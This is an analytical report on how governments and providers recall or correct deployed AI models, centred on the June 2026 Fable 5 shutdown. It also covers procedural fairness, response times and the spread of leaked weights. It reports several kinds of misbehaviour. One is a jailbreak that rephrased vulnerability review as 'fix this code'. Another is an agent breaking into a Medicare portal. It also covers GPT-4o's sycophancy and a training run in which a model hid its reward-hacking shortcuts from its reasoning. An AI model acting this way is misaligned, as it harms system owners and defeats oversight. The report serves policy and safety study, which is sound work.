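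Even if Commerce's reading is correct, the law lets it keep technology from foreigners, but a model can also be dangerous when Americans use it. A provider that could verify nationality could obey a similar order while still serving every American. The regulations also exempt software that is already widely available, so such an order might not cover open-weight models.

### The June order and the September accord

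Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which instructs agencies to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and section 3(c) provides that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing or permission before release.

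The letter imposed a licence requirement on one company anyway. This did not necessarily contradict the order, because section 3(c) limits only the order's own scheme, and a later section preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The order therefore gave developers little protection against a sudden restriction.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The companies promised internal controls on their models' abilities and behaviour, staff with enough authority to oversee them, outside assessment, and an independent board committee to review progress. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

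The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some in December. By 31 December 2026, each must form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by the same date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. An auditor might find a reason to recall a model, but the accord gives neither the auditor nor the government the power to order a recall.

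Congress could create such a power. In July, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, as DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports. According to an opinion article in CyberScoop, the bill would let the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, order developers to install the means to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. The article argues that unpredictable AI agents won't be that simple to fix. In September, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed an AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. Duball describes Congress as deadlocked and the president as opposed to legislation.

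### The states, and China

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have covered AI models costing more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly and describe the conditions in which it would do so. The developer would also have had to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure.

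The bill's final text defined a full shutdown as stopping the model's training, the model itself and any derivatives, but only those "controlled by a developer". The developer of an open-weight model would not have had to stop copies on other people's machines. A separate clause would have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the machines a customer was using, which could have stopped some of those copies. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost without considering whether people used them in risky settings.

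A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state can fine developers that break these rules, but SB 53 gives it no power to order a recall.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have banned developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban.

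Under the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, Chinese regulators can suspend a service if its provider refuses an order to correct a breach or if the breach is serious. The measures also require a provider that finds illegal content to stop generating it, correct the model and report to the authorities. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so a suspension there would not stop a Chinese open-weight model that someone had downloaded elsewhere. They are also partly a tool of censorship, since they prohibit content that undermines the socialist system.

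| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Can it compel a recall? |
|---|---|---|
| US export-control letter | Lifted on 30 June, but BIS can send others | It can cut off foreign nationals, if hosted access counts as an export |
| US executive order of 2 June | In force | No |
| White House accord | First deadlines on 31 December | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Enforceable since 2 August | Yes, for general-purpose models on the EU market |
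| EU AI Act, Article 20 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, for high-risk systems |
| California's SB 53 | In force | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Applies from 1 January 2027 | No |
| China's 2023 measures | In force | Yes, by suspending a public service |

### What a fair procedure needs

The June letter cited a statute too, so passing a law is not enough to make a recall fair. The complaints about the letter suggest six requirements:

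- *Trigger:* the law describes in advance what would justify a recall.
- *Evidence:* the agency shows the provider its findings in enough detail for the provider to check them.
- *Notice:* the provider has time to answer or make repairs, and customers have time to switch.
- *Proportion:* the agency chooses the narrowest measure that would deal with the danger.
- *Appeal:* someone independent of the agency can overturn the decision.
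- *Expiry date:* the order lapses unless the agency justifies renewing it.

The next table applies them to the three powers that regulators can use now.

| Requirement | June export letter | EU, Article 93 | China's 2023 measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Partly: national security, with no published threshold | Partly: specific for reducing a risk, vague for recall | Partly: a breach of the rules, some of them very broad |
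| Evidence | No: only spoken evidence, by Anthropic's account | Yes: the Commission must state its exact grounds | Yes, on paper: regulators must give facts and reasons |
| Notice | No formal notice | Yes, except in urgent cases | Usually: an order to correct comes first |
| Proportion | No visible test | Yes: "necessary and appropriate" | Partly: penalties rise in steps |
| Appeal | Very limited | Yes: the EU courts | Weak: courts answer to the ruling party |
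| Expiry date | None reported | None | None |

The EU does best, largely because Article 94 of the Act gives model providers the procedural rights that other EU product rules give to manufacturers. The Commission must normally give a provider at least ten working days to respond before it acts. The EU's main weaknesses are the vague trigger for recall and the lack of an expiry date.

The export letter does worst. Congress exempted most decisions under the export-control statute from the usual grounds for challenging a federal agency in court, so Anthropic would have had to rely on narrower arguments, for example that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The entry for notice is disputed. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, says officials first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that it refused. If he is right, Anthropic had an informal warning, but its customers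 had none. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic trained a classifier against the reported technique, so an order to add one might have been enough from the start.

Outsiders also need to see some of the evidence to judge whether officials apply a trigger consistently. The US has moved towards withholding it. The AI Safety Newsletter reported that, days after the June order, officials told the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to stop publishing its evaluations of models. The order's threshold for a covered model also depends on a classified test.

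### When there is no time for a hearing

Ten working days is far too long if attackers are already using a jailbreak. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the argument for acting as Commerce did. If officials believe a flaw gives foreigners access to dangerous hacking abilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical merits later, because they can reverse a mistaken suspension but may not be able to undo a cyberattack.

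Supporters of legal procedure can accept this and still insist that the second step happen soon. EU law already lets the Commission act in an urgent case without hearing the provider, but it must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the decision. American courts can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but it normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it for good reason.

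A similar limit would have made little difference to customers in the June case. The controls lasted 18 days, so an order that expired after 14 would have restored access at most four days sooner, and the government could have asked for an extension. The larger effect would have been that officials had to justify the order to a judge, with evidence, by 26 June. The judge could have examined the evidence in private if it was too sensitive to publish.

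An emergency exception can also become the normal procedure if officials can declare an emergency whenever they like. Legislators could reduce this risk by defining "emergency" narrowly, allowing only one extension and requiring the agency to publish its reasons afterwards, without details that would help attackers.

Whoever decides on a recall also needs staff who can judge a reported flaw within hours. The EU's model evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In an emergency, a unit that size might have to rely on the provider's own account of the danger, or order a shutdown before it understood the flaw.

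## Whether a correction arrives in time and hits its target

In June 2026 the US government forced Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 offline while it and Anthropic were still arguing about how serious a flaw was. Cutting off access took less than five hours, but fixing the flaw and agreeing to restore the models took 18 days. The episode is good evidence that a provider can act fast, but much weaker evidence that doing so removed a danger.

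### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic told the government several times that it planned to release Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June, and the government did not object, according to a company source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A Financial Times report, republished by The Irish Times as *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, cites people close to the matter who said that agencies within the Commerce Department had tested the model and approved it for launch. The same department imposed the export controls three days after the release.

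Outsiders had also tested the safeguards in a public bug bounty, where about 100,000 attempts produced only two jailbreaks, each limited to particular simple tasks, SC Media reported. Then researchers at Amazon, which has invested $13 billion in Anthropic and resells its models, found another way past the safeguards. Amazon took its findings to Anthropic first, according to the Financial Times. On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

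Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A company source told Axios that at 1 p.m. Washington time the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat that it did not describe. Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. On 26 June the government allowed Mythos 5 to return to a first group of more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Customers who rented Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited slightly longer.

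### Why an order about foreigners shut out everyone

The directive applied only to foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic cut off Americans too because it could not reliably check a user's nationality at the moment of a request.

A network address can suggest which country a person is in, but it doesn't show their nationality, so a provider can't distinguish a French student in Boston from an American student in the next room. Users who come through an API are even harder to identify, because the provider may know only which company's key a request carries. The order took effect immediately, so Anthropic had no time to build a check, and any mistake could have counted as an unlicensed export. It therefore cut off all users, although the order restricted only some of them.

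The partial return of Mythos 5 was easier to enforce because the government approved particular organisations. But nothing suggests that Anthropic ever found a way to check users' nationality. When the controls ended, Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to satisfy the Commerce Department, particularly on access by foreigners. If the department sent another letter with the same wording, a provider without such a check would probably have to cut off everyone again.

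### What Amazon's researchers found

Most of what the public knows about the Amazon report comes from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, the founder of the security company Luta Security, who read the report at Anthropic's request. She described the experiment in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable 5, Mythos and Opus open-source programs with publicly known flaws, along with new programs in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused when asked to "review the code for security issues" but wrote repairs when asked to "fix this code". The researchers then turned its output into scripts that test whether the repairs work, which took several manual steps.

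A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) explains the worry that an attacker could submit someone else's code, ask for a repair and learn from the answer where the code is weak. Anthropic later added that in one case the model had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic gave the same material to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, all identified the vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found. All eight of the other models that Anthropic tried on the single exploit demonstration could produce it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Kahn points out that Mythos had stood out for finding several flaws and combining them into a complete attack on its own, and the technique that Moussouris described did not unlock that ability.

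If these tests are right, the shutdown barely hindered attackers, who could have got the same results from another model that evening. But people defending their own systems lost access to Fable 5, which was the complaint in the technology executives' open letter.

However, the tests were Anthropic's own, and the company had an obvious interest in the result. Moussouris is independent of Anthropic and has advised the government on security, but Anthropic chose her, and she believed at the time that no other outside expert had read the report. Anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison in a few days, so publishing it would largely settle this part of the dispute.

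### The government's account

David Sacks wrote that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and he accused the company of putting a consumer product ahead of safety. Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that senior officials told Politico the export controls were a last resort. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access.

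Anthropic and the government agree that officials made a request before issuing an order, and that Anthropic refused the request. They disagree about how much officials explained and whether the flaw justified the request. Anthropic says the government gave it only spoken evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Amodei argued on the calls that the jailbreak was narrow, and Anthropic compared it with what other models could already do.

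The provider also had less choice between fixing the model and withdrawing it than Sacks's account implies. Security experts told the Financial Times that fixing a problem of this type would take weeks, and it took roughly that long. So on Friday afternoon, the provider could comply immediately only by taking the model down or restricting it severely.

An administration official gave Axios a different reason for singling out Anthropic, saying that no other company's model had reached the level of Mythos. That would be a good reason to worry if the jailbreak unlocked Mythos's full abilities, but it is a poor one if a much weaker model could reproduce the jailbreak's results, unless officials knew something that neither Anthropic nor Moussouris has described.

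A China-linked group may have accessed Mythos before the White House imposed export limits on Anthropic. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited one unnamed person who said that the White House had acted partly because it suspected this. Albergotti could not establish which group it was, how it had gained access or how the White House had found out. Nolan, summarizing the same story, wrote that the group had used the jailbreak that Amazon discovered, but Albergotti's article does not include that detail. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations about the jailbreak, and that the company bars access from China.

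Nobody has published evidence for the suspicion, so it is best treated as unconfirmed. If it is true, a new classifier on Fable 5 would have been the wrong remedy. Mythos had been released with fewer safeguards to a small group of approved organisations, so an intruder would probably have come in through one of their accounts or systems. The right remedy would have been to find and close off that access. Anthropic's long post about the models' return mentions no such step.

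### What the new classifier did

Anthropic worked with the government to train an improved classifier that targets the behaviour described in the Amazon report. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

That figure covers only the reported technique. Anthropic did not report how the classifier handles other wordings of the same request. This is a serious gap because the original technique was itself a rewording, in which the researchers replaced "review" with "fix". The figure also doesn't measure how many other jailbreaks exist. Even a perfect block would have prevented little harm if attackers could get the same answers from eight other models.

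Trajectory Labs' later attack on Fable 5.1 also relied mostly on requests that looked defensive or educational, which suggests that the general weakness survived. Fable 5.1 has a looser rule on searching source code, which allows something very close to the request that Fable 5 refused in Amazon's test. So within three months, Fable's provider openly permitted much of what it had built the June repair to stop.

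Anthropic warned that the new classifier it used for the repair would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but it did not publish a rate. Some users complained within days that Fable 5 had become worse at such work, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Part of Amazon's test used code with publicly known flaws, and Anthropic counts fixing identified flaws as harmless, so the repair targeted something close to a use that the company wants to allow.

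Moussouris predicted in June that any fix would weaken the model for defenders. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argued that this had happened, and that most of the organisations that need help will never qualify for Mythos. Anthropic's own warning supports her claim that the fix weakened the model for defenders, but neither she nor the company has measured by how much.

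The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agree they are "extraordinarily strong". This is encouraging, but it is Anthropic's paraphrase, and it covers both versions. If the safeguards were already that strong on 12 June, the researchers' opinion is as much an argument against the shutdown as praise for the repair. CAISI's own results might resolve this, but officials had reportedly told it to stop publishing its evaluations.

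One outside group, F5 Labs (2026), did publish a result. This research arm of a security company ranked Fable 5 first in August for both security and ability. Fable 5 scored 98.01 for security, and two other Anthropic models were within about 0.6 points of it. But F5 first tested Fable 5 after the repair, so it had no earlier score for comparison. Testers also have to know whether Fable 5 or its fallback model answered each question, a difficulty *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes in detail.

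### Undoing the GPT-4o update

OpenAI made a much better-aimed correction in April 2025, when it undid its own update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. It began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The update made the model sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a test in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, which ChatGPT supplied.

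OpenAI monitored early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, which quickly softened the behaviour. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. The episode lasted about five days, from the first user affected to the last.

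OpenAI might have caught the sycophancy before release, since some of its expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. But the company had no specific test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the small sample of users who had tried the update liked it. OpenAI released the update and later called this "the wrong call". Asking users whether they like a model is a poor way to detect flattery, because people often enjoy it.

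The rollback worked well because an update had introduced the fault and OpenAI still had the previous version. But OpenAI could not take back the advice that people had already received. It also published no measurement of sycophancy before and after the rollback. If the allegations in the families' lawsuits are right, going back one version may have reduced the problem without ending it.

### Closing attackers' accounts

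Rollback doesn't help when the model hasn't changed and the problem comes from particular users. The provider then has to find and close their accounts. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes one such case. Anthropic detected suspicious activity in Claude Code, its programming tool, in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days, it worked out the extent of the operation, closed accounts as it identified them and warned the organisations affected.

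Anthropic concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group had tried to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The attackers divided the work into small, innocent-looking tasks and told Claude it was helping a security firm with defensive tests. Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the campaign. At the campaign's peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several a second.

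A small number of the break-ins succeeded. Closing the accounts stopped them from doing more damage, but it did not recover stolen data or prevent the group from opening new accounts or moving to another company's model. Accounts that Anthropic had not yet identified could keep working during the ten days. Anthropic's announcement gives no starting date for the campaign, so outsiders can't calculate from it how long the attackers had been active before anyone noticed.

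A later case shows how much can happen in that time. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In several, criminals with suspected links to ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment, took AI keys from the victims they broke into. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

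Three weeks is a long time for attackers like these. In one of their other break-ins, they went from first access to bulk data theft within hours, and in another they used a single stolen token to take full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. It is also hard to tell that a key has been stolen, because requests made with it arrive under a legitimate customer's name.

Anthropic found only one case of misuse of Fable or Mythos models in this period, which was illicit distillation, and says the models' safeguards greatly reduce what they will do for an attacker. The absence of other cases is mildly reassuring, but Anthropic can count only the misuse it detects, and some attackers may have stayed with Haiku, Sonnet and Opus because these were good enough.

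### Twelve weeks to an email

Sometimes the people who most need to act are outside the company and can't start until someone tells them. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI research model broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Without a password, the model used a public reporting page to make a government server run its instructions. The dates come from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on press reports and OpenAI's own account.

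*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the model reached individual patients' records (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*, 2026).

OpenAI discovered the access in mid-August while reviewing its models' earlier activity because of the break-in at Hugging Face. On 10 September it emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal. Staff read the message the next day and told Australia's signals intelligence agency on 15 September, but did not ask OpenAI for details until 22 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that also show delays in Canberra.

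The email came 84 days after the access. OpenAI took about eight weeks to notice the access and nearly four more to tell anyone in Australia. It said it had wanted to send a detailed account after finishing its investigation, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

Switching off the model in August would have done little for Services Australia, because anyone else who found the same weakness could have used it until the agency learned of it and closed it. A legal deadline for notification would have shortened only the part of the delay that came after discovery. If OpenAI had been required to tell the agency within 15 days of discovery, the period California allows for reporting critical incidents to the state, the 84 days would have shrunk to about 73.

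The table compares the five cases.

| Case | From start to discovery | From discovery to first measure | Time until the response was complete | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 jailbreak, June 2026 | About two days after launch at most | About a day after officials heard of it | 18 days offline | The same abilities in other models; more false alarms |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | About three days | Hours | About two days after discovery | Advice already given |
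| Espionage campaign, September 2025 | Not in Anthropic's announcement | Accounts closed as investigators found them | Ten days after detection | Stolen data; attackers who could return |
| Stolen AI key, 2025–26 | Unclear | Unclear | About three weeks of use | Damage to further victims |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | About eight weeks | Nearly four weeks, until the email | 84 days to notify the agency | Files already accessed |

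Faults were found quickly when many people could see them at once. Millions of people used the flattering version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT within a day or so, and many complained. Nobody outside OpenAI could complain about a research model that got into a server in Canberra, and attackers have good reason to keep quiet.

Finding a hidden problem sooner usually matters more than switching off access faster. Suppose a criminal with a stolen key would break into one organisation a day for 60 days. A provider that notices after 21 days and disables the key at once prevents 39 break-ins. Noticing after seven days would prevent 14 more, while taking an extra day to disable the key would allow only one more.

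The cases are also a biased sample. Companies chose to publish some of them, and others became public because a government or a journalist was involved. The table can't include problems that nobody has discovered yet, so the typical time to discovery is probably longer than in these cases.

### When a fix hides the behaviour

A provider can act quickly on a well-understood problem and still fail because the new training changes what the model shows but leaves its behaviour largely unchanged. Google described an example in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). During one training run, it accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the reasoning the model writes before answering. A shortcut is a way to pass a task's checks without doing the task properly, such as writing code that recognises the test questions and returns memorised answers.

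Under the penalty, shortcuts that the model openly discussed in its reasoning fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who looked only at the first figure would have thought the penalty was working. The penalty discouraged the model from writing about shortcuts, and one way to avoid it was to take them without mentioning them.

This happened in training, before release, so it was not a correction to a model in public use. It was also one accidental run at one company. Google cited it only as an example of why the company doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

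The result still matters for corrections, because a provider that retrains a released model uses the same kind of process. The provider rewards or penalises something it can observe, such as the wording of an answer, hoping to change something it cares about, such as honesty. Training can improve the first without improving the second. OpenAI's flattering update had a related cause. OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and it suspects that this and other changes weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy.

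The danger is greatest when a provider measures success with the same signal it used for training. If Google had penalised visible shortcuts and then counted visible shortcuts, it would have reported a large improvement while making its models harder to monitor. A safety classifier avoids this problem because it doesn't alter the model's weights, but a provider can make a similar mistake about users. If it counts only attempts that use a known jailbreak, it will see fewer of them succeed, whether attackers have given up or switched to a different wording.

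### Measurements that would settle the matter

For each serious correction, a provider could publish when the problem began, when somebody first noticed it, when the company learned of it, when the first measure took effect and when affected people were told. OpenAI published nearly all of these dates for GPT-4o. Companies already need them for their own investigations, and waiting a few weeks to publish them would usually keep them from helping an attacker. To know what is typical, researchers would need the dates for every correction above an agreed level of severity, including the slow and embarrassing ones.

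Those figures would inform the dispute between those who rely on recall and those who want proof of safety before release. Recall can prevent much of the damage, even from fast attackers, if providers usually discover hidden misuse within hours. If they usually take weeks, while a thief needs three hours, closing an account mainly protects the attacker's later victims, and the case for stronger safeguards at launch is much better.

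Anthropic and CAISI could test whether the fix worked, mostly using work they have already done. They would write many variations of the "fix this code" technique that were not used to train the classifier, and report how many got through before and after the fix. To measure false alarms, they would count how many of a fixed set of ordinary programming tasks were blocked before and after. They would also give the harmful tasks to other widely available models, since blocking an answer in one model does little if people can get it from another.

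After retraining, testers would need to check the behaviour by some means that the training had not rewarded or penalised. To check for shortcuts, they would inspect the finished work as well as the model's explanation of it. To check for a dangerous ability, skilled testers would switch off the classifiers and try to draw the ability out again, including by further training. If they succeed with little effort, the provider has hidden the ability without removing it.

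## What revocation cannot reach once weights or copies exist

Even a fast, precise correction affects only the copies of a model that its provider runs. Outsiders may still have the model's earlier answers, a copy of its weights, a model trained on its answers, or an equally capable model from another company.

### What users keep after losing access

Anthropic cut off its customers' access to Fable 5 in June, after they had used it for three days, but they kept everything it had produced. A finished program runs without the model that wrote it. A customer who had learned of a flaw in someone else's software could still exploit that flaw until the software's owner fixed it.

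A provider that keeps records can limit some of this damage. It can search stored traffic for dangerous answers, identify the accounts that received them and warn the owner of a vulnerable system. It can also ask customers to delete an answer, but it can't check whether they did.

Defenders also keep what they learned from a model after it is withdrawn. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5, only to selected organisations that protect important software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published, reports that these organisations used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. They would still have known about those vulnerabilities if Anthropic had then withdrawn the model.

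### Training another model on the answers

A competitor that collects enough of a model's answers can use them to train its own model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of doing this with Claude, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

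That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which may not look unusual for a business customer. Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing accounts. Some shared payment methods or sent requests at coordinated times, and hundreds sent variations of the same prompt. Request metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and, in DeepSeek's case, let Anthropic identify particular researchers.

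None of the three developers had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusation. Anthropic competes with them. It already supported restricting chip exports to China, and it argues that distillation strengthens the case for doing so. It says other companies saw the same actors on their own platforms, but its announcement includes no records that outsiders could check.

Closing the accounts was a weak remedy. The developers bought access from proxy services, which resell Claude through networks of false accounts and open a new account whenever Anthropic closes one. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Even if Anthropic had closed every account for good, it could not have retrieved the answers or removed what another company's model had learned from them. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, but Anthropic had no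 control over that model, which was on MiniMax's servers.

Blocking access may still leave a copy out of date. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. This suggests that MiniMax wanted the new model's answers and would have lost something without them. Anthropic has also tightened checks on the account types that distillers abused most, shared warning signs with other companies, and started working to make Claude's answers less useful for training. These measures can reduce future copying.

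It is unclear how much ability the three developers gained. Anthropic says that the apparently rapid advances of such laboratories depend "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models, but a count of exchanges can't establish that. Someone would have to train the same model with and without Claude's answers and compare the results.

### Weights that the developer published

A developer's last chance to limit an open-weight model comes just before it publishes the weights. In August 2026, Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company did so because it considered the model so capable at finding and exploiting software flaws. In the meantime, Z.ai gave access only to selected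 security partners.

According to a news story by Baptista and Chen, the company said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Anyone who runs the downloaded weights can leave out the screening and monitoring. The training stays in the weights, but when Fasano and colleagues simulated attacks, simple tricks defeated the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

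Anthropic has a commercial interest in that comparison, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found something similar in two earlier open models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that safeguards barely hindered its tests of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model sometimes refused a task, but the testers got round this by asking a few more times.

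If Z.ai decided that publishing GLM-5.3 had been a mistake, it could delete its download page and publish a safer version. Microsoft's experience with WizardLM-2 suggests that deleting the page would achieve little. A team of Microsoft researchers published this family of language models on 15 April 2024 and took it down within about a day, explaining that they had accidentally skipped a required test for toxic output. People had already downloaded the weights. Some reposted them on Hugging Face, the site Microsoft's team had removed them from, and others made compressed versions that ran on cheaper hardware. Hosting companies offered paid access to the largest version.

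By November 2024 a hobbyist had fine-tuned that version into SorcererLM, a model for role-play and storytelling. A user of SorcererLM might never have heard of WizardLM-2 or the missing test. The team had released the weights under the Apache licence, which is irrevocable and lets anyone redistribute them, so Microsoft had little legal basis to demand that people remove the copies.

WizardLM-2 is good evidence that a withdrawn model can persist, but it isn't evidence of harm, since the researchers withdrew it over a missing test rather than a known danger. It was a strong model for its time, which gave people a reason to save it, whereas an obscure model might disappear when its developer deletes it.

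### Leaked, stolen and self-copied weights

Meta had a better legal position with LLaMA because it had given the weights to approved researchers under a licence that restricted their use. About a week after the release in February 2023, someone posted the weights on the message board 4chan as a torrent, which lets users share files directly between their computers. Meta sent takedown notices to sites such as GitHub, which hosted a script for downloading the weights. Websites can comply with such notices, but no central site can delete a torrented file from everyone's computer.

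Within another week, a programmer had LLaMA running on a laptop. Researchers also built new models from it, including Vicuna and Stanford's Alpaca. Others later used Vicuna to develop attacks on hosted models. Stanford soon took its public demonstration of Alpaca offline, partly because the model produced false and harmful statements, but the code and training data stayed public. Some of these researchers may have obtained LLaMA with Meta's permission, so the leak may not account for every derivative. But Meta had no technical means of correcting any of these models.

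A theft can be worse for the public than a leak, because the thief has reason to keep quiet. The LLaMA leak was widely known within days, so defenders could study the model. If someone stole Fable 5's weights, Anthropic might not know who had them or how they were being used, and the thief could run the model without its classifiers. Anthropic could fix the security flaw, call the police and warn likely targets. Shutting down its own copy of Fable 5 would not stop the thief's copy, and honest customers would lose access to the model.

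Prevention is therefore much more useful than correction. Weights are large files, so a company can slow copying by limiting how fast data leaves the computers that hold them. At one megabyte per second, copying a terabyte of weights would take more than 11 days, which gives the company time to notice.

An AI agent might also copy a model's weights to a machine that the provider doesn't control. The provider would then be in much the same position as after a theft. It could investigate, secure its systems and ask cloud companies to look for the copy, which would need powerful hardware to run. Switching off the original, as OpenAI did with the prototype that broke into Hugging Face, wouldn't stop the copy.

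### How far open models trail hosted ones

Recalling a model doesn't keep people from using an ability they can get from another company's model. If Anthropic's tests are right, several other models could already find the flaws in the Amazon report. More advanced abilities may take months to appear elsewhere. Several groups have estimated this delay by comparing open-weight models with older hosted ones.

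In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) compared models using an index that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models). For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best hosted model was not significantly better. They then averaged the number of days between the two dates.

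Other evaluations focused on hacking. AISI gave GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro 70 short tasks and had them attack simulated company networks. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) applied a cybersecurity version of Epoch's index to GLM-5.3. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, estimated how far GLM-5.2 lagged on hacking and overall.

Two smaller projects used public data or code that others can check. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a developer writing as yaroslavvb (2026) compared models on a single index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, combined nine public benchmarks with eight private ones, whose questions model developers can't see.

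| Estimate | Open-weight models | Ability | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson | The best available each day, January to May 2026 | General | 4, or 6 on a stricter test |
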